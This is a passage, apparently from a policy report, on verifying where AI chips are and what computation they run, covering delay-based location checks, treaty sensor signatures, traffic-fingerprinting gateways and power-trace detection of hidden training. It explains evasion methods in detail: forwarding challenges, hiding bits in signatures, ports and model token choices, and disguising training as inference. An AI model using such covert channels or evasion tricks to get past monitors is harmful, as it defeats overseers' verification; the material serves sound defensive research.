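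The check needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, to send chip X a nonce and time the signed reply.

The signal has travelled to the chip and back, and nothing travels faster than light. If v is the speed of the signal and t is the time until the reply arrives, the distance d to the chip can't be more than

d ≤ v × t / 2.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within

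200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres.

This is only an upper limit. Cables take detours, routers add delays and the chip needs time to sign, so a nearby chip might also take 10 milliseconds. The limit can still show an export regulator that a chip isn't in a prohibited country. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, which rules out Shenzhen for a chip that replies in 10. The check is more demanding near a border, because a data centre 100 kilometres from a prohibited country would have to reply within one millisecond.

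Signing could take many times longer than that millisecond. If a GPU took 300 milliseconds to sign, as the security modules in *Proof of Cloud* did at their fastest, the formula would give a limit of 30,000 kilometres, more than the distance between any two places on Earth. The verifier would have to subtract the chip's normal signing time, and an operator who sped up the signing could then make the chip seem closer than it is.

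One way around this is to use a MAC, which takes far less time to calculate than a signature. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving each chip a new secret key for these exchanges and storing it in protected hardware. If the landmark servers hold the same keys, the servers have to protect them too.

The method would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Spread over 100,000 GPUs, the servers would cost $25 to $125 per GPU each year, a tiny fraction of a GPU's price.

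The system works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so it can't track chips during shipping or storage. It also can't show who is using the chip.

### Evading a delay check

A properly designed system prevents an operator from faking chip X's location by leaving a computer in Singapore that forwards each challenge to the chip in Shenzhen. The computer can't predict the nonce and doesn't have the chip's key, so it has to wait at least 26 milliseconds for the reply from Shenzhen. To rule out an answer from a different GPU in Singapore, Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry that lists each chip and its declared site.

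Whether added delay helps the operator depends on how the verifier uses the measurements. If the verifier treats each delay as an estimate of distance and finds the location that best fits several landmarks, the operator can shift the result by holding back some replies. If the verifier uses each delay only as an upper limit on distance, holding back a reply enlarges the possible area but cannot make the chip appear closer to a landmark. With this second method, however, an honest data centre with a poor connection would fail to prove its location, and the regulator would have to send somebody to check.

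A private fibre line can make a chip seem closer than it is only if the verifier assumes a slower network. For example, if the verifier assumes that signals cover only 100,000 kilometres a second after detours and routing, it will conclude from a 10-millisecond reply that the chip is within 500 kilometres. With a fairly straight private line, the chip could be almost 1,000 kilometres away. The verifier can avoid this error by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, which no private line can exceed. The limit for a 10-millisecond reply then rises to 1,500 kilometres, still far less than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen.

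None of this helps if an attacker controls the landmark server, because the attacker can report a falsely short delay, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. Other servers might not expose the false report. Suppose chip X is in Shenzhen and a compromised server in Singapore reports a delay of 5 milliseconds, which would put the chip within 500 kilometres. An uncompromised server in Hong Kong could contradict this if it received a quick reply, but the operator can delay the replies to Hong Kong until the two measurements are compatible. The verifier therefore needs quick replies to at least two servers near the declared site, so that an attacker would have to compromise both. Preferably, different organisations would run them.

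An operator with a stolen key could skip these tricks and put the key in a computer next to the landmark server. That computer would answer instantly, so the check would show the chip as nearby wherever it really was. Nobody has yet published a way to extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU. Until somebody does, delay checks with device signatures are probably the best remote evidence of location, and much better than the network addresses that Fleet Intelligence collects.

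### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chips from reaching China after a legal sale elsewhere. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported advanced AI chips, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" at the time. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information that chips had reached prohibited users, and the department would have to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

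The main dispute is whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that NVIDIA's staff had privately told him they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word. The working H100 prototype gives it some support but doesn't show that the method would withstand a determined operator.

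The bill may not lead to signed reports. As drafted, it would accept inspections of the data centre, statements by the company or measurements of delay, according to Newsroom America. The company's statements are called attestations, but they are ordinary written declarations, not reports signed with a key in a chip. If the rules that the Commerce Department later writes accept these declarations on their own, a dishonest operator could comply by signing a false one.

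The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval it needed to go into the final version, Eastland reported. Congress still has to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

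### China's concern about back doors

China's main cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could act as back doors, hidden ways for the United States to get into secure systems. NVIDIA denies this. When some American commentators wanted a remote off switch in exported chips in August 2025, the company replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). It argued that hackers would find and use any such feature. In its December announcement, it repeated the denial and stressed that Fleet Intelligence can only read data from a GPU, not change how the GPU works.

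This answer is fairly convincing for the agent, because anybody can read its code, but less so for the chip, because a Chinese buyer can't inspect most of the firmware. The buyer might also object to what the agent does openly, which is to tell an American company how many GPUs a data centre has and how busy they are.

A delay check doesn't need most of this information. The chip has to receive a random number and return it with a signature, but it doesn't have to accept commands or report on its work. The landmark server can determine which chip answered and roughly how far away it is. According to TRT World, security specialists said location verification is possible without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data, which is plausible for a check this simple.

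### The dummy servers

The most relevant case of deception so far is an alleged scheme to pass off replica servers as real ones. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men connected with Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, prosecutors allege that the conspirators had already sent the real servers to China, so they filled the facility with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. Prosecutors also allege that one of the men pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. By June, one defendant had pleaded not guilty and the court had set the trial for November, according to The Next Web (2026).

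Reading serial numbers from labels doesn't confirm that a machine contains a working GPU. A replica without one can't sign a nonce, so a single challenge to each machine would have exposed the scheme, or at least forced the conspirators to explain why the machines wouldn't switch on. Avellar and Grunewald similarly suggest that inspectors could use serial numbers as a first check and then confirm them with attestation from a running chip.

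Better-prepared smugglers, however, could have defeated a simple challenge. The real GPUs still had the right keys, so a small computer hidden in each replica could have forwarded the nonce to China and returned a genuine signature from the chip the inspector expected. The inspector could not detect this by checking the nonce or a registry of keys, and would have to time the reply or disconnect the machine from every network before sending the challenge.

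Fleet Intelligence might have done no better if the smugglers had kept it running. If the servers contained Blackwell GPUs, they would have disappeared from the service while in transit, which NVIDIA might have noticed. But once the servers were working in China, the smugglers could have sent the agent's traffic through the original site, and the daily attestations would have passed. Hopper GPUs sign nothing for the service, so the smugglers could have run a modified agent on an ordinary computer, without the GPUs, and kept sending invented temperatures after the GPUs had left the country.

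Avellar and Grunewald propose another check that doesn't use the network. The Commerce Department would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. This would add little work for a data centre that already replaces faulty GPUs. In one study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. A smuggler would have to be able to bring any selected chip back from another country before the deadline, which would be difficult.

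The returned chip could still be a fake, or a different GPU with a new serial number on it. A device signature would be most useful here. Embassy staff could put the chip in their own isolated server and have it sign a nonce. If the signature matched the key NVIDIA had recorded for that serial number, the smuggler could have cheated only by extracting the key.

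## Systems in use: signed sensor data under arms control treaties

Arms control specialists have worked since the 1970s on a problem much like the export regulator's. They wanted to detect secret nuclear tests by burying seismic sensors, which record ground movement, in the country that might be testing. That country, the host state, would control everything around the sensors, including the route their messages took. It also worried that a foreign device on its soil might be used to spy.

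### Messages the host state can read but not forge

*The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) describes a proposal to bury American seismic sensors in the Soviet Union, presumably with Soviet ones in the United States. Engineers apparently knew how to make the sensors tamperproof, but the transmissions were still vulnerable. During a nuclear test, the Soviet Union could replace the real readings with false ones that showed no seismic activity. The United States could prevent this by encrypting the readings, but then the Soviet Union couldn't tell whether the sensors were sending seismic data or military secrets.

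Under one proposed compromise, the Soviet Union would record the encrypted messages and the United States would hand over the key at the end of each month. The people involved thought a month was too long to wait, but changing keys more often made them harder to manage safely. The United States also could not hand over the key in advance, because a host state that has the key of a single-key system can forge messages as well as read them (Simmons 1985, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*).

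Public-key cryptography separates the ability to read messages from the ability to create them. The United States would create a pair of keys, seal the private one inside the sensor and give the public one to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials could then read every message before letting it leave the country, but they couldn't forge one.

Under this arrangement, the United States could still have kept a copy of the private key and used it to fake a record of an explosion, so the Soviet Union could dismiss even a genuine record as an American forgery. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, proposed solving this by linking two or more authentication channels, with each party supplying one. In a simple version, an American unit signs each reading and a Soviet unit signs it again,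 and the record counts only if both signatures are valid. Each state has to trust only its own unit, and an outside arbiter can rely on the record unless the two states have conspired.

| Arrangement | When the host state can read the data | Who could forge the data |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with an American key | Never | The United States |
| The same, with the key handed over monthly | Up to a month later | The United States |
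| One key that both states hold | Immediately | Either state |
| Private key sealed in an American sensor | Immediately | The United States, if it kept a copy |
| One signature from each state's unit | Immediately | Only both states together |

Simmons assumed that the sensor worked properly and that cheats could manipulate only its data. A second signature would not protect against a false reading from the sensor.

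### Hidden messages in signatures

Simmons also found that a device could be used to spy even if the host state read every message, by hiding information in the part that proves the message is genuine. He called this a subliminal channel.

In his basic example, the sensor takes a 48-bit reading followed by sixteen zeros and encrypts them together. A forger who picks an encrypted message at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance that it decrypts to something ending in sixteen zeros. But suppose the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and the public key decrypts messages made with either of them. The host state decrypts the message, finds the reading it expected and lets it through. A receiver who knows both secret keys can work out which one the sensor used, and so learn one extra bit.

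More keys would carry more bits, but each hidden bit doubles a forger's chance of success. Ten hidden bits would raise it to 1 in 64.

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of subliminal channels to a 1978 American plan for letting the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos, so a hidden ten-bit message could have revealed where a missile was. The United States never used the plan. According to *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a blog post about the episode, Simmons said the reason was cost, not the flaw he had found.

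Many digital signatures have much more room for hidden messages. The TEE.fail attackers learned the random number k behind an elliptic-curve signature and used it to calculate the private key, d. A receiver who already knows d can do the reverse and calculate k from the message's hash z, the two parts of the signature, r and s, and a public constant n:

k = (z + r·d) / s mod n

The device can therefore use an encrypted message in place of the random k, and the signature will still pass every check. Simmons demonstrated this in 1985 with Taher ElGamal's older signature scheme, which uses a similar equation. In *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993), he called DSA, then the proposed American standard, "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date". Sandia had already built a signing module for treaty sensors based on the proposed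 standard. Draelos described the module in *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992).

If an AI chip signed one record a minute with a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, the signatures could hide

1,440 × 384 bits ≈ 69 kilobytes a day.

That is far too little to copy a large model from one chip, but plenty for encryption keys or a summary of the owner's work.

To use the whole channel, however, the receiver must know the chip's private key. If the receiver were NVIDIA, for instance, it would have to have kept a copy of the key, which would also let it forge the chip's records. A receiver without the key can get only a few bits from each signature. The chip would make signatures with different values of k until one contained the right bits, disguised with a secret it shared with the receiver. Leaking ten bits per record would take about 1,024 attempts per record on average,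 and 26 records would be enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

The host state can close the channel by insisting on a type of signature with only one valid value for each message, such as RSA with fixed padding. Some elliptic-curve software calculates k by a fixed rule, but nobody can check that a device follows the rule without knowing its private key. Other schemes make the device prove that it chose k properly without revealing it, though a device could still send one bit by deliberately failing the proof. The simplest precaution is to ask for fewer signatures, for example one an hour on the head of a hash chain. None of these measures prevents a device from hiding information in the readings or their timing, and covert channels in data centre traffic pose the same problem.

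### Signed data from nuclear test monitors

The largest treaty system that uses signed sensor data monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The treaty has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already collects data from stations around the world. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, describe a planned network of 321 stations: 170 seismic stations, 80 that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that detect low-frequency sound and 11 that listen for explosions in the ocean. By April 2011, the CTBTO had certified 141 of the seismic stations.

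In the newer of two formats for continuous data, a station sends its readings as follows:

1. It collects a few seconds of readings from each instrument and signs each instrument's data separately.
2. It combines the data into a frame, adds a sequence number and signs the whole frame.
3. It sends the frame to the data centre in Vienna, which can check the signatures with the station's public key.
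4. The station and the data centre compare which numbers they have sent and received.

The station must be able to store at least seven days of data in case the connection fails. It also reports whether its clock is synchronised and whether anyone has opened the door or lid of the equipment vault. The data centre signs the commands it sends to the station, such as an instruction to calibrate an instrument, and the station checks them before acting.

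In the 1990s, the Sandia paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key signatures for treaties with many members. With a message authentication code (MAC), every state that could check a station's data could also forge it. The test ban treaty had 182 signatories by 2011.

### Key handling and certification

Each station keeps its private key in tamper-resistant hardware and reports any attempt to interfere with it, according to Coyne and colleagues. The CTBTO runs the system that issues the certificates, but the station's operators generate the keys, request the certificates and install them, according to the programme for its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* in April 2026. In the proposal Adleman and Rivest described, the monitoring state would have created the keys. Where the operators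 work for the host state, the hardware has to let them order a new key without being able to copy it. Operators don't necessarily need to visit the equipment to change a key. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) reports a test in which a data centre sent a signed command to change a station's keys and retrieved the new public key.

These systems were harder to put into practice than their cryptography would suggest. In 2000, Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, in *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations*, called the correct implementation of authentication "problematic", partly because operators and manufacturers had not received detailed specifications. Sandia tested the signing equipment's physical security, intrusion alarms, software and remote key changes. Before a station in Nevada could join the network, Sandia carried out a mock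 inspection, and then a team from the treaty organisation visited. Some stations had to run for at least three months before certification.

Signing data at the station still leaves a risk at the data centre that receives it. An early security review from Sandia, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), identified the Vienna data centre as a possible single point of failure. It also recommended that stations keep their own copies of recent data, which would help if somebody altered or deleted the centre's copies.

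No state is widely known to have forged a station's data, but this is only weak evidence that the signatures would stop a determined state. Few states have tested nuclear weapons since 1996, and forging one station's data would do little to hide a test because the explosion's seismic waves also reach stations in other countries.

### Sealed cameras and plant monitors

Safeguards on civilian nuclear material rely more on physical access. Under the main treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks these declarations through inspections and uses cameras to monitor important areas between visits. The cameras authenticate their images and have housings designed to show whether anyone has opened them. Inspectors also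 put seals on containers and equipment and later check that the seals are intact.

Sandia has designed sensors on similar principles. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) covers a family of devices that can include cameras, door switches and motion detectors. It requires each device to sign its data at the source, number every message and destroy its private key if it detects tampering. An earlier Sandia design, the *Authenticated In-Plant Process Monitor*, could sign readings from up to sixteen industrial instruments twice a second. The system had tamper protection, and it sent the readings unencrypted so that the plant's owner could see what was leaving the site.

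Sometimes the host state wants to read the data and remove secrets before inspectors see it. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a device called the Red Box, which checks that data came from genuine sensors, signs it and gives it to the host state first. The host state can black out sensitive parts before passing the rest to the inspectors, who can still confirm that what they receive is authentic. The inspectors would have to agree beforehand on what the host state may remove, since it could otherwise black out evidence of a violation.

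A state can also end the monitoring. In June 2022, Iran removed cameras that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency knew of the removal immediately, but signatures could not replace the footage the cameras would have recorded.

Some of Sandia's own engineers doubted that equipment in an adversary's hands should rely on secret keys. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, call such systems "brittle" because they fail completely once somebody extracts the key. They examined alternatives that measure hard-to-copy physical features, as GPU fingerprints do, but concluded that the known methods require processing much more data.

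### Applying these methods to accelerators

Signing at the source, numbering every message and reporting when somebody opens the equipment would all suit AI chips. Simmons's double signature could also help answer the objection that a rival state can't trust NVIDIA. The GPU could sign each activity record with its NVIDIA key, and a guarantee processor made by the inspected state could sign it again. Neither NVIDIA nor the state could then invent a record alone, because a valid record would need both signatures. The state could still refuse to sign a damaging record, so the inspector would have to treat a missing signature like any other missing record.

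The inspected state would probably also insist on reading each message before it left the country. That is easy for an hourly record, but the reply to a location check can't be held while an official reads it. An automatic filter could confirm that the reply contained only a nonce and a signature of the right length, but it couldn't rule out bits hidden in the signature.

Sealed cameras might be useful in data centres too. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could use AI to fake the video in a remote inspection. A camera that signed its images inside a sealed housing would make this much harder, but the servers it filmed could still be dummies.

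The number of devices is a much bigger obstacle. The test ban network has 321 planned stations, while one large data centre can have 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers. If a team could inspect and seal 20 servers a day, it would need 625 working days to finish that data centre. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections effective but too costly for routine use by the US export control agency, whose budget is small for its task. Inspectors would therefore have to certify a model of chip once and then check random samples.

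Treaty sensors also have only one job, and their design can stay the same for years. An AI chip is a commercial product that the inspected party owns, wants to run as fast as possible, and frequently repairs and updates with new software. Petrie and Aarne's separate guarantee processor comes closest to a treaty sensor, since it could keep a simple, public design while the AI chips changed.

The most important difference is what the devices measure. A seismic sensor records waves that the host state can't easily alter or keep within its borders, whereas an accelerator's meter records the accelerator's own work, and that count can't be checked against measurements from a chip in another country.

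This makes missing data much more serious for AI chips. The test ban network requires its continuous stations to deliver at least 98% of their data, so a station can be silent for a week each year. If a state switched off its own station during a nuclear test, the other stations could still detect the test. But if an inspector let 100,000 chips running at the A100's speed omit 2% of their records, the operator could hide about 4.4 × 10²² operations a day, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in seven and a half months.

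## Measurements taken outside the chip

If an operator runs a secret training job on a chip that logs nothing, the verifier has no signature to check. Numbered records or a lifetime total could expose the gap, but only if the chip ran the approved firmware throughout the job. If the operator never enrolled the chip, the verifier won't expect any records from it. Stronger signatures don't solve either problem, so researchers have looked for evidence from the cables, power supplies and people around the chips.

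### Closing gaps in the chips' own logs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to stop an operator from hiding or deleting workload certificates, the proposed signed statements that link computation to particular jobs. One is the count of certificates in storage that the operator can't edit. The others are:

- **Continuous memory.** Chips keep their certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents without power. The verifier gives each chip a password at start-up and asks for it later. A chip that has restarted in the meantime no longer has the password.
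- **Compute accounting.** The GPU-hours on the certificates have to add up to the time the chips were running, so a missing certificate leaves hours unexplained.
- **Offline licensing.** Chips send in their certificates regularly and lose some of their functions if no confirmation arrives in time.

Licensing gives an operator the strongest reason not to withhold records, but it also gives the verifier a way to switch off another country's chips. The paper suggests a milder version, in which a few of the operator's own chips issue the licences and the verifier watches their communications. The verifier then knows about every licence but can't refuse one.

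All these methods rely on software inside the chip. Compute accounting also needs a reliable record of how long the chips ran, because an operator could falsely claim they were switched off. An electricity meter could check that claim.

### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that rival states should stop trying to build AI chips or general-purpose processors that both sides trust. Researchers have shown that a factory could sabotage a chip by changing its dopants, the impurities that determine how its transistors conduct. This leaves the circuit layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably miss it. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and Cankaya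 writes that they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes removing the layers one by one, scanning each and comparing the result with the published design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the inspectors would still have to show that the design itself had no back door. In 2026, Ilhan and colleagues surveyed ways to verify chip design and manufacture. They found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

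The argument for signing inside the chip is that only the chip has direct access to the work it does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that outside devices have to infer what a chip did, which leaves room for error and deception. The same error becomes more serious each year, because data centres keep growing and developers need less and less computation to reach a given capability, so a hidden 5% of a data centre's work could train a more dangerous model. Precise measurement might also require making and installing millions of sensors or network taps, one for every AI chip.

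But the same paper questions whether current AI chips are secure enough for this. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. When one chip does the work and reports on it, better security can make the chip slower or delay its release. A separate monitor can be simple and can come from a supply chain the verifier trusts, and the states can attach it to chips already in use.

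Monitoring without a shared chip still requires trusted hardware. In Cankaya's design, each state trusts its own processors, and both inspect only simple parts such as optical fibres. This is still difficult, because a device that reads signals from a fibre contains a complicated processor, and securing one for a single country's use takes years. An export regulator that accepts NVIDIA's hardware probably doesn't need such a design. For rival states, monitors outside the chip look more realistic in the near term, because neither side has to accept the other's chips.

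### A gateway that fingerprints traffic

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for the links between a data centre and the outside world. They reason that a hidden job is much less useful if its results can't leave the building. Network taps hash everything that crosses the links, and the verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data in case the verifier asks for it later.

Each side has reason to suspect the other's equipment. The operator worries that the verifier's tap will leak business secrets. The verifier worries that the operator will hide messages in details that nobody checks, such as the port number a computer picks for each new connection. A choice among 28,232 ports carries

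log₂ 28,232 ≈ 15 bits,

so 18 connections would be enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

For data leaving the building, the gateway works like this:

1. In advance, each side's device picks a random number and commits to it, for example by sending a hash. Both then reveal their numbers, a and b, and combine them as r = a ⊕ b. The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of r is 1 where a and b differ and 0 where they match. If a is 1011 and b is 0110, r is 1101.
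2. A component called an active warden replaces port numbers and similar fields with these joint random numbers and sets unused padding to zero. It keeps a table so that replies still reach the right computer.
3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the operator can't signal through the gaps between them.
4. The verifier's processor hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash down a dedicated optical fibre.
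5. A splitter on the fibre gives the operator an identical copy. The operator calculates the same hash from its own data and confirms that nothing else went out.
6. The operator's re-timing device passes the hash on, which removes any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself. Another splitter lets the verifier's processor confirm that the hash hasn't changed.
7. The verifier and the operator each record when the hash arrived.

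Neither side can control r, because each had to commit to its number before it saw the other's. Fixed values would be simpler, but outsiders could predict them and hijack connections. The splitters need no such protocol. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibres, with no electronics, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

Months later, the verifier can pick any hash and require the operator to produce data that match it, along with the model, inputs and settings that generated them. All of this goes into an isolated facility, which reruns the work and reports only whether the result matches.

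Cankaya would put at least three small clusters in that facility, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result would leave unless all three agreed. The GPUs that rerun the work don't have to be trustworthy, because a small, secure processor gives them the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so a compromised GPU couldn't simply copy it.

### Random challenges

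A verifier who samples from the operator's own log can never pick a record that the operator left out. The gateway solves this for traffic, because the verifier has hashes of everything that crossed the links and can choose among them at random.

If a fraction p of the records is false and each challenge exposes any false record it hits, k random challenges all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. As in the earlier spot checks of signed logs, the chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

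1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For 0.1% misreporting and 3,200 challenges, this gives

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

For a 95% chance of detection, k has to be about 3/p. This doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 challenges work as well for a huge data centre as for a small one.

Repeating the audit catches smaller frauds. An operator that falsifies 0.01% of its records has a 73% chance of passing one audit of 3,200 challenges, but only a 2% chance of passing all twelve monthly audits in a year.

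However, 0.1% of a large data centre's traffic is a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs answering users' requests could send out up to 1,260 petabytes (1.26 million terabytes) a year. A 0.1% share would be 1,260 terabytes, while the weights of a large model might take up one terabyte. If the operator disguised a stolen or forbidden model as ordinary answers, p would be about one in 1.26 million. The verifier would need about 3.8 million challenges a year, or one every eight seconds, to have a 95% chance of finding it. That may be practical if the checks are automatic and each covers a short answer. Cankaya expects a mature system to screen millions of jobs a day.

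The operator would have to store all this traffic. The hard disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This estimate assumes a very wasteful format in which every token travels in its own 200-byte message. The verifier could guess the contents of such short messages by hashing each of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens, but hashing 100 packets together prevents this.

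### Leaks through model outputs

The worst remaining leak is through the model's answers. Computers round numbers at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and occasionally the token that the model outputs. If the verifier accepts these differences when it reruns a job, the operator can encode a hidden message by choosing between acceptable tokens.

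Cankaya and colleagues put the room for hidden data at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

At 40 Mbit/s, a one-terabyte model would leak out in about 2.3 days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is answering requests at full speed and the operator controls all the outputs.

The main remedy is to make the rerun exact, so the verifier doesn't have to accept any differences. The operator would log everything that affects the rounding, including the hardware, software versions, random seeds and the number of requests the GPU processed together. Cankaya, who has reproduced a four-billion-parameter model's results exactly in software, says that last number is the only setting affecting the arithmetic that changes from moment to moment while a model is running. The Chinese company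 DeepSeek has published software that gives repeatable results on a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed. Alternatively, the warden could add a little noise to the model's token probabilities to mask the rounding differences, but this is still only an idea.

Faked breakdowns leak much less, roughly one kilobit a day for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Such a cluster would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, and the moment when an answer breaks off can carry about 13 bits.

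The gateway also can't detect signals that bypass it, for example by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters, enclosures and jamming could keep these below a kilobit a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 250 years to leak. But an operator could use a forbidden model inside the data centre and send out only a short answer, such as the solution to an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say the verifier also needs to check how the chips spend their time.

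So far the gateway is a design with a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. In the worst-case estimate, 100,000 GPUs send out about 320 gigabits a second, more than 8,000 times as much. Faster parts exist, such as wardens other researchers have built that run at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of network taps to monitor trading. But nobody has built the whole gateway in hardware or tried to break into one. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

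### Taps inside the data centre

Taps between servers or individual chips could detect hidden work even if its results never left, but they would have to handle much more data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples. Tapping the links between neighbouring GPUs would also require modifying NVIDIA's proprietary NVLink hardware.

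If the GPUs run in confidential mode, the tap records only ciphertext unless the operator hands over the keys. Nobody yet has a complete method for checking that the captured data came only from the declared program.

As a compromise for data centres that run trained models, Cankaya proposes sealing off each group of a few hundred GPUs and tapping only its links to the rest of the data centre. The heavy traffic between GPUs would stay inside the group. For training, the sealed group might have to include the whole cluster.

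Cankaya also suggests testing the chips' memory directly. The verifier fills it with random data that can't be compressed, then asks for the contents of random locations. If the answers are correct and arrive too quickly to have come from another machine, the memory had no room left for a hidden model. Filling the fast memory of a group of GPUs would take tens of minutes, so this would be an occasional check. Early experiments have begun.

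### Estimating computation from power

A power meter doesn't need any cooperation from the chip. In principle, a verifier could use its readings to calculate N, the number of operations:

N = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt,

where P is the power in watts and e is the number of operations the chip performs per joule of energy. If the A100 in the earlier example drew a steady 400 watts, it would use 1.44 million joules in an hour. At 6.3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, N would be about 9.1 × 10¹⁷.

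*Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that e varies with the number format, how much data the chip moves, the clock speed, the cooling and the age of the hardware. This makes the verifier's estimate uncertain, and even small errors leave a lot of room for cheating. If the estimate could be wrong by 10%, an operator with 100,000 chips running at the A100's pace could hide about 2.2 × 10²³ operations a day, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 46 days.

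*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on the computation that a given power trace could conceal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that this limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work.

### Recognising training from its electrical pattern

A chip's power use over time can also show what kind of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces from an H200 GPU while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Weight updates during training were especially easy to recognise.

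They then disguised training as inference in four ways. Their improved detector caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, even when it had no examples of that disguise. For the fourth, a diluted form of low-rank adaptation (a method that trains only a small set of extra weights), it caught between 48% and 88%. A separate test that looked for each weight update raised detection to at least 98%.

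In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chip's own telemetry to detect ML training with 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU. Their worst result against disguised training was 43%. The method needs no extra equipment, but the host can falsify the telemetry.

### Checking declared work against supply current

Both detectors learn what training looks like, so a new way of disguising it might defeat them. Kimpson's study of supply current, published in November 2026, instead taught a program what the declared work looks like and had it flag everything else.

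The equipment was a current probe clamped around the auxiliary power cable of one H200, which took almost 200,000 readings a second. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current during 62 runs. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The hidden work was training, disguised in five ways:

- alternating it with inference
- running it alongside inference as a second program
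- varying the timing of its steps
- padding it
- lowering the GPU's power limit

The program scored each five-second window by how unusual it was compared with recordings of the declared work. Kimpson set the threshold so that about 5% of the windows in a separate set of recordings scored above it. In continuous monitoring, a new window began every second, overlapping the previous ones, and an alarm started when the program flagged three out of five consecutive windows.

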